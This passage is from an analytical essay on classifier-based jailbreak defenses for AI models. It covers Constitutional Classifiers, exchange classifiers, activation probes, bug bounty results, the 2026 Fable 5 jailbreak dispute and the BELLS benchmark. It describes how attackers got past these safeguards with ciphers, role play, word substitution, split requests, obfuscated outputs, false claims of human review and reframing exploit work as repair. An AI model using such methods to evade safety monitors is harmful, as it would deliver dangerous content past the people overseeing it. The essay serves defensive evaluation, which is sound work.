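The held-out attempts may also have influenced the thresholds. The researchers chose the pair of thresholds for the two classifiers that caught the most attacks in "our jailbreaking dataset" while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below set limits. The paper doesn't say that they left the 5,681 attempts out of that dataset. If they included them, the reported result is somewhat too favorable. The effect was probably small, because two numbers can't hold much information about thousands of prompts and the limits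 on refusals left little choice.

Repeated development could have mattered more. Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers combine jailbreaks into an evaluation set, use it to improve the system, and update the constitution when evaluations reveal a weakness. If the team did this with the held-out attempts, those attempts influenced the training data as well as the thresholds. It would have been safer to keep one set of techniques unused until the system was finished.

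The held-out attempts were also new only to the input classifier, since the output classifier never receives the prompts and the answers they produced may have resembled its training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out techniques made the chat model perform worse, so its answers looked more suspicious.

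The output classifier's result therefore doesn't show that it learned to handle unfamiliar data. The result does support checking answers, since an attacker who invents a new disguise for the question may still get a familiar kind of answer. The input classifier's test was harder, and its results are better evidence about whether training on known patterns protects against new ones. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report cites the overall result as evidence that defending against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely new ones. The experiment can't show this by itself, because the classifiers were trained on many categories at once and the overall result combines both classifiers.

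All ten questions fell within the constitution, so none of this tests how the classifiers handle content outside it. The researchers did not train the classifiers to recognize other harmful requests, such as a request for a bank robbery plan.

To cover another subject, a developer writes a new constitution and generates new data. Anthropic used the same method to cover biological weapons in May 2025. The version it tested before release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of earlier attacks that had succeeded in the bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. These are good results on familiar attacks, and they suggest that the method isn't specific to chemistry.

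### What the scaling results say about parity

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, and the results fit the idea that more capable models make better monitors. Larger classifiers caught more attacks while refusing harmless requests at the same rate. For input classifiers, the gap in performance between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as size increased. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless questions from the chemistry tests.

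The results suggest that a monitor can be less capable than the model it protects. The later system used Haiku to guard the larger Sonnet, and it did better than Sonnet guarding itself with written instructions. The researchers tested Sonnet with instructions alone, with instructions to reason step by step, and with instructions plus 32 examples. The trained Haiku classifiers let through the fewest attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. For this narrow task, specialized training mattered more than the difference in general ability between the two models.

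More training data also produced large improvements, and more kinds of transformation generally did too. The researchers tested the transformations with only a quarter of the usual training data, so the benefit might differ in the full system. Still, the result is useful evidence about pattern-level categories, because a longer list of known disguises helped the classifier with disguises that weren't on the list. A filter made of fixed rules could not be expected to generalize this way.

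The rule against coded communication makes the Haiku result harder to interpret, because a classifier that blocks ciphers doesn't need to decode them. On the day Anthropic published its results, the jailbreak researcher Yuekang Li predicted in the SecurityInfoWatch article that a user could still get past the defense with encrypted text if the chat model could decode it.

### The public challenge of February 2025

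Anthropic opened a week-long public test that same day, February 3. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons, to answer eight forbidden questions. The company counted about 300,000 exchanges, roughly 3,700 hours of effort and 339 participants who passed at least the first question. Two days after the test began, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

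Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, but had needed to supply parts of an answer and change the prompt substantially for some questions. The other two got answers to every question, but not with a single strategy that qualified as a universal jailbreak.

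Anthropic's later post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the one universal jailbreak to a bug bounty program. This presumably refers to this challenge. It can't refer to the two-month test of the prototype, because Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in that test.

Anthropic estimates that the successful participants spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth, so a strategy that worked on some questions did not automatically work on the others. The answers that passed were also less complete than those from a helpful-only model, earning about 70% as many points on Anthropic's grading scale across the eight questions, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

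Attackers in the challenge had some advantages over real ones. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough correct detail, which a person trying to build a weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could retrain them when it noticed a new attack. But a real attacker could take far longer than a week.

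Anthropic lists four strategies that worked best, all well known by then: ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier, role play (often set up in the system message), harmless words substituted for the names of dangerous chemicals, and text meant to give the classifier or model new instructions.

The success of ciphers is especially informative because Anthropic had trained the system to block them. The definition of forbidden content covered these attacks, but the system failed to enforce it. This also supports Li's prediction, though Anthropic doesn't report whether the output classifier failed to recognize the ciphers or recognized them and scored them too low. The natural remedy would be a more capable classifier in the first case and better training data in the second.

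Word substitution exploits a different limit, the separation between the input and output classifiers. If a user and the model agree to call lemons "potatoes" in a cake recipe, an output classifier that reads only the recipe cannot identify the real ingredient, however capable it is. The input classifier is supposed to catch the agreement, but it must do so before the recipe is written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) later identified this separation as a central weakness of the design.

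## Constitutional Classifiers++ and the attacks that prompted it

During 2025, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), repeatedly found ways around Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get harmful content past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and that the company patched this weakness. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguard to address the "underlying vulnerability class" instead of patching that one attack. The new structure was presumably the one Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026.

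### Two weaknesses with a common cause

Cunningham and colleagues sorted the attacks that still worked into two classes. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request across harmless-looking segments of a longer text and has the chat model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt.

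Both attacks exploited the same feature of the old system, which judged the prompt and the answer separately. Anthropic could have treated them as two more patterns and added examples of each to its synthetic training data. That would probably have helped against the disguises in those examples, but the system would still have judged prompts and answers separately.

Output obfuscation is the clearer case. If the model is told to call lemons "potatoes", the forbidden recipe could match, word for word, one given to another user who asked for an actual potato cake. A classifier that reads only answers must give both recipes the same score, however much it is trained.

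In a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains the whole request, but in pieces. If someone scatters a question about lemon cake through a long parish newsletter, the input classifier has to find and assemble the pieces before anything suggests that they belong together. The chat model then assembles them in its answer, often in a form resembling a cipher. Anthropic had trained its input classifier to block ciphers, but that classifier was not applied to the answers.

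These attacks make the answers less useful to the attacker, because a model answers less accurately when it also has to handle a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model nearly useless for hard science. The researchers are still concerned, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues' finding that more capable models lost less accuracy under jailbreaks supports this concern.

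### A classifier that reads both sides

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. While the chat model writes its answer, the classifier checks the exchange again every few tokens and can stop the answer at any point. The system stores its processing of the prompt, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation at each check. In the cake example, the classifier would evaluate the recipe together with the agreement about potatoes.

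Cunningham and colleagues showed their ordinary input classifier the answers as well, rather than training a special model. Any improvement therefore came from letting the classifier read the answers, not from new training examples of the two attacks. If the diagnosis is right, the change should also help against codes and ways of splitting a request that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a longer list of patterns might not.

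Wei and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how a model was trained, whereas this weakness was in how Anthropic had arranged its safeguards. The reasoning is similar in that developers find out why a group of attacks works and then fix the cause. Content categories still determine what the classifier blocks, and the constitution now covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

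Even with this change, the classifier has to be able to work out the code once it has both halves. It also checks only one conversation, so it can't catch someone who spreads the pieces over several.

### Thirteen jailbreaks against two

Anthropic compared the old and new designs through its bug bounty program. Participants tried to find one strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

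Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query was less than half as high for the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. To see how much chance could explain, suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a probability p = 0.245 of turning up there. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

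(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ + 105p²(1 − p)¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

A difference this large in the exchange classifier's favor would therefore appear about one time in four even if the new design were no better. The calculation also assumes the vulnerabilities are independent, which makes the evidence for the new design look stronger than it is, because a participant who finds one jailbreak can often adapt it into another.

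The results for full universal jailbreaks are even less conclusive. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions from the old system and one did from the new, which are similar rates (0.58 and 0.44 per 100,000 queries). The one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for the other four, but a single case is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

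The systems compared also differed in ways other than what the classifier could read. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is more serious. Anthropic built the exchange classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the old output classifier was a smaller model. Some of the gain could have come from a more capable model reading the answers. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier that read only answers would have separated this effect from the effect of reading the full exchange.

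The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the new exchange classifier refused about half as many conversations as the other system, so its better results did not come simply from being stricter.

### Two stages instead of one

Running the larger classifier on every answer made the safeguard use 50% more compute than the old pair. The next version used a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Because a flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, many false alarms are acceptable there, and Anthropic set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming.

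The second stage was an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third of its size. Around 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the large classifier on everything would cost 1 unit, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The total saving was larger, a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, because the newer Haiku model and a more efficient way of running it had already cut the cost to a third.

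A cascade can catch only what its first stage flags, so an attacker who fools that low-compute classifier never faces the better one. This doesn't seem to have weakened the defense much in the bug bounty. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, and no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions.

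### Reading the model's own activations

Most of the remaining cost came from running the first stage on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the chat model produces anyway. After each token t, the probe calculates

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

where

- ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, from all layers of the chat model joined together;
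- W contains one learned weight for each number in the list, and b is a learned constant;
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number z into a probability;
- p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

The number inside the brackets is called a logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 gives about 95%.

This takes little computation. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

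Such a simple classifier needs careful training. One problem is that a single odd word can produce a high logit, so the researchers average the logit over 16 consecutive tokens. Another is that the labels apply to whole exchanges, as they did for the first output classifier, so an ordinary loss would push the probe to rate an opening shared by forbidden and permitted recipes at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

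w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ), summed over all tokens k

where z_t is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the logit is −4 when the lemon cake recipe mentions the oven and 3 when it mentions lemon zest. Considering only those two tokens, the zest receives more than 99.9% of the weight. The probe can rate the oven as harmless at almost no cost. In a bread recipe, a logit of 3 anywhere would also receive a large weight, and the probe would pay heavily for the false alarm.

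The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attempts were not used in training. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. But different red teamers often use the same techniques, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would catch a family of attacks it wasn't trained on. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

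Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe uses different evidence. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which slightly inflated the result, but they report that equal weights did almost as well.

### Probes and safety-capability parity

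The probe suggests another way to meet the demand for safety-capability parity. A separate classifier built from a smaller model may be unable to interpret a request that the chat model can. A probe uses the chat model's own activations, so if the model has decoded a Base64 request in order to answer it, the decoded meaning may already be available to the probe. If so, when the chat model becomes able to interpret a new kind of request, the monitor does too.

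This is an interpretation, since Cunningham and colleagues justify the probe on the grounds that it takes little compute and makes different errors. They did not test whether it has a particular advantage on ciphers. The probe can also fail to recognize a harmful meaning that the model represents. A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so it will miss a meaning that the model represents in a more complicated way or that looks unlike anything in the probe's training data. A probe trained on one model also won't work on its successor without retraining, because the activations will differ.

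Anthropic adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final answer. The earlier research on refusal gives some reason to doubt this. Ordinary jailbreak prompts lower the refusal feature, and representation rerouting, which also relied on internal states, failed against attackers who adapted to it. A probe for harmfulness could still work when a jailbreak suppresses refusal, if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. But the 7,000 exchanges can't settle this, because they were a fixed set of attacks that nobody had revised to beat the probe.

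### The production system

The final system has the probe read every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 exchange classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives an innocent question about yeast a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the combined logit is −0.6, so the classifier lowers the estimated probability of harm from about 95% to about 35%. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage.

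The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the old design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

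Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust than the cascade before it. If the two systems were equally robust, the production system would have one or none of the six vulnerabilities found across both about half the time.

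The last three systems all read both sides of the exchange, and there is better evidence that this feature helps. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the true rates were equal, a result this favorable would occur by chance about one time in 22. But the later systems also used newer classifier models, and Anthropic changed the bounty program along the way. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice and raised the largest reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and so lowered the number of vulnerabilities per query.

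The reduction in compute is much less uncertain. The production system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the exchange classifier and about 1/29 as much as the old pair. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the classifiers in the 2025 paper added 23.7%.

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real conversations without affecting what users saw. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that earlier figure was not statistically significant. The drop is about a third compared with Anthropic's newer version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of exchanges. The production system refused slightly more often than the two systems without a probe. The rate is probably higher for biologists and chemists,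 because the probe raises false alarms on scientific requests.

### Jailbreaks from outside the bounty program

The bug bounty results understate what attackers can do. Participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the program did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

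Part of the difference may be that Anthropic gave its government testers unprotected versions of the models, details of the safeguards and the classifiers' actual scores. Someone who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that a change helped, while a bounty participant sees only that the system blocked the prompt again. Although the weaknesses the testers found were real, their success overstates what most attackers could do, because a real attacker would normally have only a participant's access.

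In February 2026, a month after the paper, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads Anthropic's August risk report as showing that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and doubts that even UK AISI is close to the limit of what is possible. If so, a month with few or no jailbreaks reported through the bug bounty is weak evidence that a system is secure. Davies said in a December 2025 talk that UK AISI had eventually jailbroken every system it tested, though the time this took had changed.

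Classifiers can also fail because they aren't running. Cunningham and colleagues warn that software errors can get past safeguards as effectively as any jailbreak, and Anthropic later found a large error of this sort. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking classifiers for contractors who rate and test the company's models. The error lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. The setting also disabled the logging that might have revealed the problem. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now considered it more likely that other such errors existed.

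The classifiers have done better in actual use than against experts. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it knew of no universal jailbreak for them that had become public since May 2025, a better result than it had predicted. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported privately. Many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so the company expects that fixing one may also stop unreported ones. But the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

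## The Claude Fable 5 classifier built for one reported jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic had to fix a jailbreak because the US government had restricted its two newest models over it. The company trained a classifier specifically against the reported technique. The classifier's results are hard to interpret, partly because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the technique was dangerous.

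### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that pass blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as deliberately strict and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

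Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave US officials a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented.

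Accounts of that day conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. An official complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at the launch, and it maintains that the government approved the release.

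The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, according to a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### A request for repairs

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report before the controls took effect. Anthropic gave her a copy, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they presented the task as a repair. They then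 took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

In the cake example, a user might paste in a botched lemon cake recipe and ask the model to correct it. A content classifier that reads the answer should catch this, since the answer is a lemon cake recipe. Software is harder because the request may be honest. Fixing a flaw requires finding it first, and the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. Moussouris therefore denies that the technique was a jailbreak and argues that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defense.

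Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits. They also block much of "low-risk dual use", but should allow benign work such as debugging. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low-risk otherwise. This rule is awkward for a classifier to enforce because the exchange doesn't show what other models can do. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

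Anthropic handles the uncertainty with a "safety margin", knowingly blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests within the margin is "minor", and one that obtains a specific harmful behavior is "narrow". Anthropic considers both less serious than a universal jailbreak. A larger margin creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks because the classifier blocks more harmless requests that somebody could get past it.

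Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether the same kind of request would get Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code.

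### What the 99% measures

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report". Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure therefore measures how well the classifier stops the attack it was built for. At most, it covers new wordings of a known technique. Anthropic gives no separate rate for variants of the technique, unrelated attacks or attackers who adapt to the new classifier, so the figure can't be compared with results on held-out attacks.

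Anthropic also doesn't say who ran the test, how many cases it included or how much they differed. If the cases were independent, it would take about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Three hundred near-copies of one prompt would be much weaker evidence.

According to Anthropic, researchers at US CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But that judgment also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

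When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so some users whose requests are blocked may still get much the same information. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, but it means the 99% figure is not the share of attempts in which a user fails to learn about a flaw.

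Anthropic doesn't report the new classifier's benign refusal rate. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every request to repair code would also stop the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. The launch figure of under 5% doesn't provide the rate, because it predates the new classifier and counts sessions instead of requests.

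In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense. She has no measurements either, but Anthropic's admission supports her prediction that a fix would have this side effect. The classifier has probably learned a broader category of request than the phrasing in Amazon's report, because a filter that had learned only that phrasing would rarely interrupt ordinary debugging. That could help it catch variants of the technique, though nobody has published a test.

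Anthropic has since loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, which it had made very broad so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, while work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. If most of the blocks it removed were mistakes, the original classifier was far stricter than it had to be. The cybersecurity classifier may also be stricter than necessary, but the biology result can't establish that.

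### Sorting jailbreaks by severity

In mid-June, while the models were still offline, POLITICO's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were developing a framework for assessing security flaws in new models and guiding government intervention. According to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter that summarized the report, the framework would consider how far a jailbreak bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what its real-world consequences were.

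Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early draft within days. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding four scores gives a provisional level. The last column of the table shows the criteria applied informally to Amazon's finding.

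| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools allow | None, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Some, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | The technique quickly produces a working attack, with little skill in using language models | Moderate, since it took several manual steps |
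| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, once the press had described it |

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

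Pattern, failure mode and content all suggest how to build a safeguard, while severity helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first and how quickly. The severity criteria resemble the terms in the estimate of harm before a fix. Capability gain affects the harm per use, and the ease and discoverability of a technique affect how many people use it each day. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

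By this standard, Amazon's finding needed no urgent response. Anthropic built a classifier for it anyway, and accepted more false alarms, while the government was keeping both models off the market. The framework might have prevented that outcome if both sides had agreed on the score, but they probably would not have, because they disagreed about capability gain, which can determine the result by itself. Under the draft, assessors may raise a level when the rubric underestimates the real risk, but may never lower one.

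In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the framework but point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate their severity. They propose an independent organization that would receive reports, score them consistently and notify every affected company. In August, they described a shared framework as only "beginning to emerge". According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter left his department to decide whether to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

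### Later claims about Fable 5

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that expert testers were still trying. It also opened a reporting program for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the program pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and participants may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's program for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks is much more restrictive, so outsiders are more likely to learn about failures of the cybersecurity classifier.

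The most prominent claims come from a jailbreak researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Soon after the launch, Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents together, and published the model's supposed system prompt. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards. A leaked system prompt wouldn't count under the severity framework, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

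In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models. They named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest case and mentioned only an alleged narrow jailbreak for Fable 5. That doesn't refute Pliny's claim, but to confirm it, someone would have to apply one strategy to many forbidden tasks and compare the answers with those of an unguarded model, as Anthropic's bug bounty graders do.

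Franco's tests of Fable 5 are more systematic. Plausible, plainly worded requests worked best, which resembles how Amazon's researchers got past the original classifier. But the results don't isolate the new classifier's effect, so they can't show whether training it against one reported jailbreak made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak in other ways.

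## General-purpose models as monitors

Anthropic trained its repaired Fable 5 classifier against one reported technique. A developer could instead ask a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, whether each conversation is harmful, without training it on jailbreaks. This should work better against unfamiliar attacks, according to the parity argument, because a monitor as capable as the chat model can understand the same disguised requests. Researchers at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris have tested the idea twice, with different results.

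### Five products and six general models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five products sold or released as safeguards with six general models. The "bitter lesson" is an observation from AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialized ones. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 undisguised prompts, including harmful requests in eleven categories, and more than 5,000 disguised ones from three families of jailbreak:

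- syntactic attacks, which change the text itself, for instance by encoding it in Base64 or reversing it;
- narrative attacks, which put the request into a ready-made story or persona;
- generative attacks, in which PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly.

The general models received a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The test covered only single prompts, without the chat model's answers.

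| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Direct requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Grok 2 | General | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| LLM Guard | Product | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
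| NeMo | Product | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| LangKit | Product | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper prints the headings of the two detection columns the other way round, almost certainly by mistake. A second table gives each system's results on direct requests by category, and the averages match the column headed "adversarial". For Lakera Guard, for example, both are 66.5%. The paper's text also describes LLM Guard and Prompt Guard as good at detecting some jailbreaks and nearly useless on direct requests, which fits only the corrected headings.

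The correction matters because it weakens the paper's main claim. All six general models have a higher BELLS score than any product, but three products caught more jailbreaks than Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 did. NeMo beat DeepSeek V3 on jailbreaks and on direct requests, and still ranked below it. The reason is the formula. In every row, the score equals

½ × (1 − share of harmless prompts flagged) + ¼ × (jailbreaks caught) + ¼ × (direct requests caught)

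so a system that never flagged anything would score 0.5. Giving false alarms half the weight is a defensible choice, since most prompts are harmless, but it means that the ranking doesn't show which system detects the most jailbreaks.

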